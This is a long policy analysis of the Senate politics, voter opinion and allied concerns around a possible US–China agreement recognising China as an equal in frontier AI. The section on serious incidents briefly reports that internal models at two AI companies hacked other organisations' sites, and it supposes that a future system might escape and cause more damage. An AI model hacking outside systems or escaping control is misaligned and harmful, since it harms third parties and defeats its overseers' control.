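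Warren was therefore asking for both an agreement with China and tighter restrictions on it. These demands are compatible because the agreement would address what either country's systems might do, while the controls address which country has the better systems. Washington negotiated missile limits with Moscow throughout the 1970s and 1980s while it and its allies banned the sale of a long list of goods to the Soviet bloc. A senator can also see the controls as the reason Beijing would negotiate.

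Neither position implies accepting China as an equal. Someone who wants tight controls usually wants the United States to stay ahead, and someone who wants a safety agreement may only want fewer accidents. Warren could support both and still reject a council on which China had a veto. Whether a member supports a deal with China on AI would therefore reveal little about how they would vote on equal rights.

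Wanting both an agreement and chip controls is consistent, but it makes an agreement harder to negotiate. Beijing has repeatedly objected to the controls, and relaxing them is the most obvious thing Washington could offer in return for limits on Chinese laboratories. Mallaby would consider that trade. If the Democrats who most want an agreement also insist on keeping the controls, an American negotiator would have to offer something else that Xi values. Larson and Shevchenko's work suggests that this might be status. But many Republicans would find equal status for China the hardest concession to accept, so a negotiator might have to choose between losing Democratic support by relaxing the controls and losing Republican support by treating China as an equal.

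### The count in the new Senate

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. They will hold 56 Senate seats, including two independents who sit with the party, by the Associated Press's count (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (PBS News, 2026) calls their House majority the largest since 1992, and NBC News expects it to be 259 to 176. The new Congress begins in January 2027.

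If all 100 senators vote, 67 must consent to an Article II treaty, and 34 can block it. In the incoming Senate, the president would need 11 Republicans even if every Democrat voted in favour. In the outgoing Senate, where Democrats hold 47 seats, the president would have needed 20.

| Step, if all 100 senators vote | Votes needed | Republicans needed now, with all 47 Democrats | Republicans needed from January, with all 56 Democrats |
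|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to a treaty | 67 | 20 | 11 |
| End debate on an ordinary bill | 60 | 13 | 4 |
| Pass the bill once debate has ended | 51 | 4 | 0 |
| Override a veto | 67 | 20 | 11 |

A congressional–executive agreement would thus need only four Republican senators and no House Republicans. House Democrats could lose 41 members and still reach 218. A treaty would usually need that ordinary law as well, to bind the companies, so a president who chose the Article II route would need a two-thirds Senate vote in addition to the votes to pass the law.

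Winning 11 Republicans may not be much harder than winning four. In Stevenson's *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, the congressional scholar Sarah Binder says a bill moderate enough to win four Republicans might attract a dozen or more, because so few senators are in the ideological centre. On this view, a president would get either almost no Republicans or enough for a treaty. Other experts in the article see little room for any bipartisan lawmaking in the next two years.

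Van Hollen would like to abolish the filibuster, which requires 60 votes to end debate. He challenged Schumer for the party leadership on 1 December and lost. AI was not the issue in that contest, but Mesa expects the result to keep the filibuster in place (*Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*). If Democrats did abolish it, they could approve an AI agreement by ordinary law without any Republican votes. A treaty would still need a two-thirds vote because the Constitution requires it.

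All these figures assume that the Democrats stay united, which is optimistic. Only 17 of their 47 senators signed the letter in September. Others may agree with it but not have been asked to sign. Even if every signatory is still in the Senate in January, a treaty would need another 50 votes. Each Democrat who votes no adds one to the number of Republicans required. If six voted no because the deal relaxed the chip controls, the president would need 17 of the 44 Republicans.

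The change of majority would also put Democrats in charge of the committees. By custom, the senior Democrats would take over, so Warren would chair the Senate committee responsible for export controls and Gregory Meeks, who led the House letter, would chair Foreign Affairs. They could hold hearings on an agreement and demand documents without anyone's permission. The new chairs would be friendlier to supporters of talks than the current ones, but a president who wanted to trade away chip controls would find Warren harder to satisfy than Scott.

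Congress could also unite against the president. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute told Newsweek that coalitions large enough to override a veto are no longer inconceivable, particularly for bills that return power from the presidency to Congress. Such a coalition would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House. A bill modelled on the Iran review act, requiring Congress to review any AI agreement with China, would fit his description. It could attract Democrats who distrust Trump and Republicans who distrust Xi, and may well be easier to pass than an agreement.

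### What New START cost

The Senate last approved a major arms treaty with a rival on 22 December 2010, when it consented to New START by 71 votes to 26, with 65 needed. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed inspectors from each country to visit the other's bases up to 18 times a year. All 58 members of the Democratic caucus voted for it, along with 13 of the 42 Republicans.

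The same 13 Republican votes would be two more than needed in the new Senate. The president would need a quarter of the Republicans, whereas Barack Obama won almost a third. But Obama's treaty was easier to accept than an AI treaty would be. Russia already had as many strategic warheads as the United States, so equal limits did not require the United States to give up a lead. The two countries had been inspecting each other's missiles for most of the previous two decades. The treaty also covered weapons that belonged to the two governments, so no company stood to lose money.

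Obama had to make concessions to win Senate votes for the New START treaty. He promised more than $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads, and assured senators in writing that the treaty would not limit missile defence. The Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, voted no anyway. Obama pressed for a vote before the new Congress took office, because Republicans had gained seats and he would then have needed several more of their votes. Richard Lugar of Indiana, who had done more than any other Republican to win approval, lost his party's primary in 2012, partly because of complaints that he was too willing to work with Obama.

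An AI treaty would need a similar bargain. The request from Garbarino and Moolenaar for federal computing resources suggests that Republicans might want public money for American AI in return for supporting the treaty, perhaps for data centres, research, or military systems. That spending would be compatible with a cap on the size of each training run, since both countries could still build more capacity. If the treaty capped total compute instead, the extra data centres would soon violate it.

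### Which clauses would move votes

Equal decision rights would probably lose the most Republican votes. None of the demands in the September letters would give Beijing a vote on American AI policy, so even the members keenest on an agreement have not asked for one. Senators who endorse American primacy would have to explain why a Chinese official could stop a training run in the United States. A council that could only recommend changes would lose fewer votes, because both governments would have to accept each change, and the American government might have to return to Congress to do so.

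A different mix of people would object to Chinese inspectors at American laboratories. Trade groups that oppose U.S. government tracking of their chips would oppose Chinese inspection of their models more strongly, and many Democrats also fear espionage. The Senate faced a similar problem when it consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and it attached a condition that samples taken by inspectors in the United States could not leave the country for analysis. A similar condition could require that model weights and code stay on site. China would be entitled to ask for the same protection, and inspections would then be weaker in both countries.

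A president who ended the chip controls would lose votes in both parties, including those of Democrats who signed the September letter. Given the unanimous committee vote for Cotton's bill and the decision to add three restrictions to the defence bill, a president who promised China the best American chips would start with very little support. The president might be able to allow more sales of older chips, because Congress has so far left the H200 alone.

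Verification is the most likely way to win over doubters. The 17 senators asked for it, and it addresses the concern of the National Institute for Public Policy and others that China would break rules the United States kept. Cotton's chip-tracking bill could help with verification. He intends it to stop smuggling, but inspectors counting the chips in a Chinese data centre would need much the same information. However, nobody voted for the bill with a treaty in mind, and Beijing might refuse to let American trackers operate inside its laboratories.

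Preserving the American lead would matter just as much to the senators at the June hearing. They would therefore have reason to prefer a cap on each training run, which would leave American companies with more chips, to an equal ceiling. A pause would also protect the lead while it lasted. But the more a president tried to reassure the Senate that the lead was safe, the more often Chinese officials would hear that the agreement was designed to keep China second.

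Limits on third states could appeal to both parties. The House Democrats want to stop advanced AI from spreading, and a Republican could present China's promise to restrain its exporters as a concession by Beijing. If the limits stopped other countries from building frontier AI but left China free to continue, they would also give China the status of a holder, though few senators would need to mention it. The 1967 cut-off did much the same in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which 83 senators approved.

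## Which president could do it, and what voters would accept

The same agreement could pass the Senate under one president and fail under another. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with a foreign government and also with legislators, parties and interest groups at home. The leader can sign only what those domestic groups will approve, and Putnam called that range of agreements the "win-set". If 34 senators would reject any treaty that gives China a veto, such a treaty is outside the American win-set, however well the president gets on with Xi Jinping.

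A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully tell the other side that the Senate will accept nothing more generous. But if it is too small, it may not overlap with the other country's, and then no agreement is possible.

### Why a hawk might find it easier

After Richard Nixon announced in 1971 that he would visit Beijing, Senate Democratic leader Mike Mansfield said that "only a Republican, perhaps only a Nixon" could have got away with it. Wright (2026), in *Donald Trump's Nixon Moment That Wasn't*, notes that the remark has since become a common saying in Washington.

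In 1998 the economists Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi turned the idea into a model. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) explains the reasoning. A president has specialists and secret intelligence, so he knows more than voters about whether a rival is ready to cooperate. Voters see only what he proposes. If a dove proposes peace, they cannot tell whether the facts favour it or whether he would have proposed it anyway. A hawk would normally prefer confrontation, so when he proposes peace, voters infer that the facts favour it.

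The model applies only if the president knows something that voters do not. The president has less of an advantage in knowing what AI systems can do, because companies know more than the government about their own systems and anyone can read the public test scores. But voters would still depend on the president to judge whether Chinese laboratories were cheating.

In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested the idea with survey experiments that compared how Americans judged the same kind of peace overture from a hawkish and a dovish president. Voters had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it, and they were more likely to see a hawk who did so as a moderate. The hawk's advantage lasted whether the overture succeeded or failed. Experiments like these isolate the effect of reputation well, but a real president's opponents would have months to tell voters what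 to think of the deal.

Goldfien argues that the hawk's advantage depends on elections. An unelected leader has less need to convince voters, so a dove in that position can act without persuading them. On this theory the best pair is an elected hawk and an unelected dove, such as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, or Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt. Both of Goldfien's cases are successes with this pairing, so they cannot show how often other pairings fail. Xi also may not fit the dove's role. Wright quotes Jon Czin, a former CIA analyst of Xi, as saying that Xi "is not a dealmaker".

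### The price a dove pays

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium*, argue that doves can get arms treaties through the Senate but have to pay more for them. In their model, an American politician gives each situation a score of

(1 − m) + γ × m / (m + f)

Here m is the share of American resources that goes to the military, f is the rival's share, and γ measures how much the politician cares about outdoing the rival. Hawks have a high γ and doves a low one. In an invented example, the United States spends 15% and its rival 10%, and a treaty would cut these to 9% and 6%.

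| Politician | No treaty | Both sides cut | Only the United States cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk (γ = 0.9) | 1.39 | 1.45 | 1.34 |
| Dove (γ = 0.4) | 1.09 | 1.15 | 1.10 |

A hawk and a dove both like a treaty that the rival obeys. If the rival cheats, the hawk is worse off than with no treaty, but the dove is still slightly better off because the dove wanted to spend less anyway. A senator who doesn't know whether the rival will cheat therefore learns a lot from a hawk's signature but very little from a dove's.

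A dovish president needs someone else to vouch for the treaty, ideally a legislator who knows the subject and is more hawkish than most colleagues. The endorser can demand something in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. Kreps and colleagues show that the endorsement is informative even if everyone knows the president made concessions to get it, because the endorser would demand more to support a treaty that the rival was going to break.

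Their list of 15 major arms control agreements since 1945 fits the argument fairly well. Republican presidents signed nine, none of which drew more than six votes against it in the Senate. Of the six that Democrats signed, the Outer Space Treaty passed unanimously, but three others drew between 15 and 26 votes against, the Senate rejected a ban on nuclear tests in 1999, and SALT II never reached a vote. Still, the two parties' ratification rates do not differ significantly, so the evidence that Democrats have to concede more to win ratification comes mainly from the bargaining over particular treaties.

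Nixon promised the military a new submarine and a new bomber in 1972, something Henry Kissinger said the administration was "determined to do anyway". Jimmy Carter had to court Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat known for his expertise on defence, to win support for the SALT II treaty. Nunn wanted the defence budget to grow by at least 4 to 5% a year in real terms, while Carter had asked for 3%. Carter announced about 4% on 12 December 1979, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the treaty's chances about two weeks later.

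The second comparison is between treaties with more similar terms. George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia had no inspection system of its own, and the Senate approved it with no votes against. Barack Obama's New START had an inspection system, and Obama had to commit the modernisation money to get it approved. Even then, he struggled to find an endorser. His officials contacted the Arizona Republican Jon Kyl at least thirty times without winning his support, before Bob Corker of Tennessee agreed to back the treaty. Some of Obama's extra difficulty came from worse relations with Russia after the war in Georgia and from a more partisan Senate, so a Republican president might have faced some of it too.

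In AI, the equivalent of a dove is a president who would slow American laboratories whatever China did. Senators would suspect anyone who had campaigned for strict AI rules of wanting to do this. Bessent, by contrast, said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). If he later backed a mutual limit, he would be more persuasive to doubters than the 17 Democratic senators who have already asked Trump to consider a pause.

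### Trump, until January 2029

Donald Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145% early in his second term, but in Beijing in May 2026 he called Xi "a great leader". Wright, who worked on Joe Biden's National Security Council, says Republican hawks would have attacked a Democrat mercilessly for this but were "largely silent" about Trump.

Their silence fits the theory of the hawk's advantage, but it has other explanations. Wright thinks Trump has cowed them, which would make their silence party discipline rather than trust in his judgment. The summits also required very little of Republicans, who did not have to approve Chinese inspectors or vote for limits on American companies. But when they did have something to vote on, many backed the new chip restrictions. The response to the summits therefore shows that Trump can change his tone towards China without much opposition from his party,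 but it is poor evidence of whether Republicans would accept a treaty.

The senators who sponsor the chip bills would be the first Republicans to object to a treaty. To win their support, Trump could offer money for American AI or release the weapons that Taiwan is waiting for. Releasing the weapons would win votes in Washington but anger Xi, who might then reject the deal.

In the new Senate, Trump would need Democrats more than Republicans, and they have their own reasons to refuse. *Will Trump Give Away the Farm in Beijing?* (2026), by Guha and Sagatelova of the centrist Democratic group Third Way, attacked him from the hawkish side just before the May summit, calling for stronger export controls and no use of chips as a bargaining tool. Some Democrats would also want to deny him a victory. In the model, this partisanship has the same effect as hawkishness, so Trump might have to make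 the extra concessions that the theory expects of doves. He could make them in domestic regulation. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, says the administration has been running a secret licensing system for frontier models and that members of Congress have demanded its publication. Publishing the rules and putting them into law might win Democrats over without taking anything from China.

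Responsible Statecraft's *On China, Trump wants to be Mr. Nice Guy now* (2026) doubts that a friendship between two leaders can produce lasting change without broad support in both countries. Trump cannot run again, and Republicans will increasingly look to his possible successors. He is therefore more likely to call China an equal in a statement, or to expand the system of incident warnings, than to get the Senate to approve equal votes over training runs.

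### A more hawkish Republican

A Republican who took office in January 2029 with a harder line on China would be the best placed to sell an agreement but probably the least interested in one. In the model by Kreps and colleagues, moderate hawks have the advantage. A president who is too hawkish won't make even the smallest concession the rival would accept, so no treaty results.

Nixon went to Beijing because he wanted China's help against the Soviet Union. A president who accepted China as an equal in AI would need a similarly strong reason. The danger of terrorists using AI might be one. Another might arise if Chinese models overtook American ones, because a limit applied equally to both countries would then mainly restrain China.

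Such a president would face objections from companies that did not want limits and from conservatives who dislike any international control of AI. Many Democrats have already asked for an agreement and would find it awkward to vote no. The president could satisfy most Republicans with policies that both he or she and they already wanted, such as strict chip controls and more weapons for Taiwan. But these are the policies Beijing most wants relaxed, so China would have to value its place in the agreement for its own sake. The easiest text to defend at home would probably give both countries the same duties without mentioning their rank.

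It is unclear whether Beijing would prefer to deal with a hawk. Goldfien thinks foreign leaders value an elected hawk's ability to deliver on a deal, but he also cites recent research suggesting that foreign governments and publics prefer doves as partners because doves are sincerely committed to diplomacy.

### A Democrat

A Democratic president would have the most support within their own party for an AI agreement, but making one would probably hurt them the most politically. Nearly every Republican could object on principle, for partisan advantage, or both. Democrats worried about looking weak might also want to prove their toughness before backing an agreement, as Guha and Sagatelova's attack on Trump suggests.

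This president would need someone to endorse the agreement as Corker did. That person would have to be a Republican with a hawkish record on China and enough technical knowledge that colleagues would follow their lead. In return for support, the president could offer money for military AI, or for defending water systems and power grids, where a group linked to the Chinese state has been planting the means for future attacks. The president might also offer to write the chip controls into law. Moscow does not seem to have objected to the military spending that Carter and Obama promised senators. Beijing might object if the money went to computing power for the Pentagon, because that would come close to what the agreement was meant to limit.

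Clare (2014), in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation*, argues that a dovish leader facing a hawkish opposition has more leverage abroad, because a rival state has reason to offer concessions that help keep the dove in office. Beijing might therefore accept stricter inspections in China if a Democratic president asked for them, and the president could then point to them in the Senate. However, senators could still demand more after the president has signed.

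A Democratic president might avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote altogether if winning it were too difficult politically. Kreps and colleagues expect growing polarisation to push Democratic presidents towards executive agreements. Such an agreement would be easier to make than a treaty, but also easier for the next Republican president to abandon.

These predictions could all turn out to be wrong, and each can be checked.

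| President | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Republicans accept warm statements and warning channels, but not Chinese votes over American laboratories | A dozen Republican senators back a text with such votes, or the party revolts against a mere warning channel |
| Hawkish successor | Little interest in an agreement, but a low price for approval | An early offer of equal duties to Beijing, or Republican demands as heavy as those on a Democrat |
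| Democrat | Approval is possible, but only for large payments to hawks | Many Republicans vote yes without them, or the treaty fails after a respected hawk has accepted them |

### What voters say

Voters have rarely paid much attention to arms treaties. Just before the New START vote in December 2010, a Pew survey cited by Kreps and colleagues found that a majority supported the treaty but 83% had heard little or nothing about it. An AI agreement with China would probably attract more notice, because many people use AI themselves.

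Americans are wary of China but willing to deal with it. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that favours strict chip controls, surveyed 1,000 Americans with YouGov in early May and found that they see China as a rival or adversary rather than an ally or potential partner. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026), a September report for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, found that more than half of the public supports cooperation and engagement with China, including a growing number of Republicans.

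Many voters also misjudge which country is ahead. From 22 to 28 June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked a panel of adults whether the United States or China was more advanced in AI. More than a third named China (Seth, 2026, *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*). A president could tell these voters that an equal limit would stop China from pulling further ahead, but they might prefer that the United States spend more on catching up.

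Concern about AI itself is much wider. An AP-NORC poll published on 8 October found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. People were more worried about others using AI to do harm than about AI threatening humans by itself. That should help win support for an agreement that keeps dangerous systems from criminals and terrorists, whatever rank it gives China. A September poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

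When pollsters bring competition into the question, the answers depend on how they describe the cost.

- Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that 8 in 10 registered voters in December 2025 favoured careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The careful option did not say that the United States might fall behind.
- Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) did mention that risk in an April survey, and a majority of voters still chose stricter rules.
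- The Politico Poll of September 2026 asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. Americans were split, though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. According to Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, Trump's voters were particularly likely to put a priority on the lead.

The most direct evidence on an agreement comes from ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), which Morning Consult conducted in May for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Morning Consult asked 750 Republican voters whether they would support or oppose "President Trump negotiating this kind of agreement with China". Of these voters, 47% supported it strongly and 30% moderately, while 9% were opposed and 14% were unsure. This much support is striking in a party whose senators compete to restrict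 China. But respondents were judging an agreement as the pollster described it, and the question named a president most of them had voted for. Their answers might have been very different if it had named a Democrat.

None of these results shows that voters would accept China as an equal. People who want AI slowed may want an American law that applies to American companies, or a deal under which China stops and the United States stays ahead. Even the Republicans who told ARI that they supported an agreement were approving of a negotiation, not of a Chinese official's right to block a training run in Ohio. A pollster could ask about that right directly. Support would probably fall sharply, especially among Trump's voters, but it might recover somewhat if the question added that American inspectors would have the same power in China.

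### Companies as endorsers and opponents

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from the summer of 2026. The letter calls for the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" AI development carried out by AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it, according to the Center for American Progress. The letter doesn't define how the pacing would work, so its signatories can support it without agreeing on what China should get.

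In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he wants the government to be able to block risky training. He also wants laboratories to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. One such wait would be shorter than most estimates of how far China is behind, so the United States could try it without Chinese consent. Repeating the wait before every new generation of models could use up the American lead unless China waited too.

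Trump's adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves and keep out competitors. If senators believe this, the laboratories' endorsement will carry little weight, even though they know the technology best. In the model, a hawk's endorsement persuades because the hawk has reason to refuse, so a laboratory would be most convincing if the agreement clearly cost it money.

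Chip sellers such as Nvidia, whose chief executive travelled to Beijing with Trump in May, would gain from a deal that relaxed export controls and lose from one that capped total computing power. Nvidia can also present sales to China as a way of winning the AI race. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) explains that the administration wants as much of the world's AI as possible to run on American models and hardware, even when the customers are Chinese.

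Arms treaties involved few interest groups of this kind. Kreps and colleagues warn that their argument may apply less well where companies have money at stake, as in trade, because the president has to win over more people with concessions and has less of an information advantage. A president of either party might have to bargain with companies as well as senators over an AI agreement.

### What a serious incident would change

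In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. The companies paused training on new models, then largely resumed after strengthening safeguards. The Center for American Progress thinks the shock helped make leaders in Washington and Beijing more willing to talk. It also suspects that the Chinese Communist Party fears a rushed American model more than anything Chinese companies might build.

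If another American system escaped and did more damage, Beijing would have a better case for equal inspection rights, because the United States could hardly claim to be the safer holder. Americans might instead demand stricter rules at home. In the ARI poll, 81% of Republican voters already wanted the federal government to be able to delay a model that national security experts judged seriously dangerous.

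An attack that Americans blamed on the Chinese government would narrow what a president could get approved, even if the blame was mistaken. In August 1979, during the debate on the SALT II treaty, news broke that the Soviet Union had a brigade in Cuba. The troops had been there since around the time of the 1962 missile crisis, but the report delayed the Senate's hearings and weakened confidence that Washington could catch Soviet cheating. Dan Caldwell, a historian of the treaty debate whom Kreps and colleagues cite, believes the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in the second half of that August.

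An attack by criminals using a Chinese open-weight model would be the hardest case to predict. A president who wanted an agreement could cite it as proof that both governments must control who gets such systems, while opponents could say that China had armed the attackers. Both arguments would have some merit, and much would depend on whether Beijing helped find the culprits.

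## What the United States has promised its allies

Only the United States and China would have to sign an agreement making China a co-equal holder of frontier AI, but Washington has been asking many other governments to help it stay ahead. The third part of the Action Plan proposes to turn the American lead in data centres, chips and models into "an enduring global alliance" and to keep adversaries from free-riding on it. In the introduction, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio write that the United States "and its allies" must win the race.

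The US government wants to export American AI hardware, models, software, applications and standards to every country willing to join its alliance, because it thinks that countries it doesn't supply would buy from America's rivals. In return, it expects allies to copy American export controls and not to "backfill", or sell China what American companies may not. If they backfill, it would use secondary tariffs or the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to foreign goods made with American technology. It also wants allies to match all future American controls, so an ally that agreed would be accepting restrictions before they were written.

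The White House did not promise its allies that China would stay in second place, so it could supply them all with American AI and still sign an agreement with Beijing. But if it accepted an equal ceiling on compute, it would give up the aim for which it had recruited them, which was to stay ahead of China.

### What Washington has signed

The American AI Exports Program, which carries out the export offer, makes its promises to companies and gives foreign governments no rights. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* invites industry groups to propose complete AI packages, which American officials will then present abroad. Approved groups get faster decisions on export licences and priority for federal credit, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*. The International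 Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026) reports 78 applications by July. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* notes that foreign firms seem to be ineligible to take part, so a Japanese company could apparently buy a package but not help to supply one.

Pax Silica is a group of governments that Washington formed in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) names the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel as the founding signatories and counts 25 signatories by August 2026. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* also lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates as founders. India has joined, and the European Commission announced in June 2026 that it had signed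 for the EU (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*).

The Pax Silica Declaration commits its signatories to very little, using verbs such as "encourage", "seek" and "intend". It comes closest to a promise in saying that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. The signatories also want to coordinate the protection of sensitive technologies from "countries or entities of concern", though they do not name China. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, describes the declaration as a non-binding political message that introduces no new policies. Members do get what the Atlantic Council calls "concierge" help with buying American AI.

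In September and October 2025, the United States also signed Technology Prosperity Deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea. These are non-binding memoranda on AI, quantum computing and other fields, which plan for joint research and cooperation between the governments' AI testing bodies. The Japanese and South Korean deals also cover AI exports and the protection of sensitive technology. The United States suspended work on the British deal that December over a trade dispute, so allies have seen how easily it can set such a promise aside.

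| Commitment | What an ally can expect | Legal duty on Washington |
|---|---|---|
| AI Exports Program | Packages from American companies, with official backing | None towards foreign governments |
| Pax Silica Declaration | An effort to provide access to AI technology | None |
| Technology deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea | Joint research and testing | None |
| Defence treaties with Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries | Help against an armed attack | Yes, but the treaties do not mention AI |

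A president could therefore recognise China as an equal holder of frontier AI without breaking any of these AI agreements. The allies' objections would be political and would depend on what each had given up because it trusted Washington to maintain its policy.

### What allies have given up

Some allied companies have already lost business in China. The Dutch firm ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the lithography machines that print advanced chips, had to stop selling advanced equipment to Chinese customers, according to the Elcano Royal Institute. After direct American pressure, South Korean firms restricted sales of memory chips and limited upgrades to their factories in China.

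Siding with Washington can also bring Chinese retaliation. Seong-ho Sheen gives an example in *US-China Mutual Vulnerability*, a Pacific Forum collection that includes Dunn (2022). After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defence battery, Beijing retaliated against Lotte, the company that had provided the site. Lotte had to close 87 of its 112 hypermarkets in China, and one estimate put its losses at $2.2 billion.

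Allied companies were still following American restrictions when Trump let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. The Elcano Royal Institute sees this as a concession to Nvidia's chief executive rather than to Xi. If that is right, a Dutch or Korean exporter could conclude that Washington makes exceptions for companies with access to the president.

An agreement that relaxed the controls might repeat this on a larger scale, although allied companies would also regain customers. Sheen wrote in 2022 that South Korea traded more with China than with the United States and Japan combined, so its chipmakers could be among those that gain most. Allies would then have more reason to object to the timing of the relaxation than to the relaxation itself. If Nvidia could sell at once while ASML waited for two governments to change their rules, the Dutch would still be losing sales under a policy that the United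 States had already begun to abandon.

Recognition would also conflict with what Washington has invited its allies to do. The Pax Silica signatories list "frontier foundation models" among the technologies they want to work on together. Under a nonproliferation-style agreement with two holders, Britain, Japan and South Korea would have to stay below the frontier while China kept developing frontier models. The promise to seek access for trusted partners could compensate them, but only if it were much firmer. The Elcano Royal Institute expects allies to get priority over ordinary customers if supplies run short, though no text guarantees this.

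Washington would also find it more awkward to warn allies against Chinese AI after signing a treaty that gave China equal rights, but it could continue to do so. The treaty would set out what China may build, and buyers could still decide for themselves whether to trust it. The United States accepts Russia as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, for example, and still urges European governments not to depend on Russian reactors and fuel.

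### Taiwan's place in the bargain

Nvidia's most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so the American lead in compute depends on an island that Beijing claims. Yet Taiwan is not a full member of the American alliance. It attended the first Pax Silica meeting as a guest, and The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) did not list it among the members in June.

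Allies worry most that Trump will bargain with US support for Taiwan. In 1982 the Reagan administration assured Taipei that it had not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales to the island. Trump said before the May summit that he would raise the sales with Xi, and afterwards acknowledged that the two had discussed them in detail. The Straits Times' *US allies fret over how Trump might play his Taiwan hand* (2026) reported in September that Asian allies feared he would soften his support for Taiwan in return for an economic win. Japan and Taiwan were urging him to hold firm, partly because of the island's role in chip supply.

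Talks on AI would give Xi another chance to ask for a halt to the arms sales. A president who wanted China to limit its training runs might be tempted to delay weapons for Taiwan in exchange, since a delay costs American companies little and requires no vote. But if the delay made a blockade or invasion more likely, it would endanger the supply of chips on which the American lead depends. It would also undercut any assurance to the Senate that the United States would keep its advantage in compute.

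The terms could affect Taiwan even if nobody mentioned its status. Inspectors counting advanced chips would have to start at Taiwan's factories, so Washington and Beijing would need its cooperation while excluding it from the negotiations. A ceiling on total compute would also reduce demand for Taiwan's chips, weakening one reason other countries have to protect the island. A cap on the compute used in each training run would have a much smaller effect, because companies could keep buying chips to serve their customers.

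### Japan's fear of an American admission

Japan has no nuclear weapons and relies on an American promise to defend it, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Japanese experts have therefore long opposed any American statement accepting that the United States is vulnerable to Chinese missiles. In the Pacific Forum collection, the Japanese analyst Masashi Murano bases his objection on the stability–instability paradox, which the strategist Glenn Snyder set out in 1965. According to this idea, if two countries can each destroy the other, a nuclear war between them becomes less likely, but a limited war may become more likely because each expects the other to avoid escalation.

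Suppose China is considering seizing the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls. To use invented numbers, the islands are worth 4 to Beijing, and a nuclear exchange with the United States would be a loss of 100. If Chinese leaders see a 5% chance that a fight over the islands would end in such an exchange, the expected loss is 5 and they hold back. If an American statement lowers their estimate to 3%, the expected loss falls to 3 and the seizure looks worthwhile. Japan can thus lose protection even though the risk of nuclear war has fallen.

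This worries Japan more than it used to because the balance of conventional forces has changed. Murano explains that during the Cold War the United States had the stronger air and naval forces in Asia, so its Asian allies depended less on nuclear escalation than its European allies did. China has since gained the advantage in missiles that can hit targets in the region, and its coast guard is more than twice the size of Japan's. Murano also fears that Washington would limit its missile defences to satisfy Beijing, leaving itself more exposed to North Korea.

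*A Precarious Triangle* (Schoff and Li 2017) describes a workshop that Carnegie held in May 2017 for American, Chinese and Japanese experts. Most participants agreed that the United States was vulnerable to Chinese retaliation, but they disagreed about whether it should accept this vulnerability. Some Americans and Japanese thought instability might be useful, because fear of escalation can deter small attacks. The Chinese participants rejected this reasoning. One argued that China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first kept these weapons out of its disputes with neighbours.

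The objection is weaker against a bare admission of vulnerability than against the restraint that might come with it. Chinese planners already know how many missiles they have, so an American admission may hardly change their estimate of the risk. Murano concedes that China will probably become more assertive as its arsenal grows, "regardless of what Washington says". South Koreans were also much less concerned. Sheen found in 2022 that Seoul was preoccupied with North Korea and had not begun to debate American vulnerability to China.

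### Whether the objection carries over to AI

No ally relies on an American promise to use frontier AI in its defence, and fear of American AI is not what keeps China from seizing the Senkakus. Calling China an equal in AI would therefore not directly weaken any existing American deterrent in the way Japanese experts fear, though allies might take the remark as a sign that Washington was losing interest in them.

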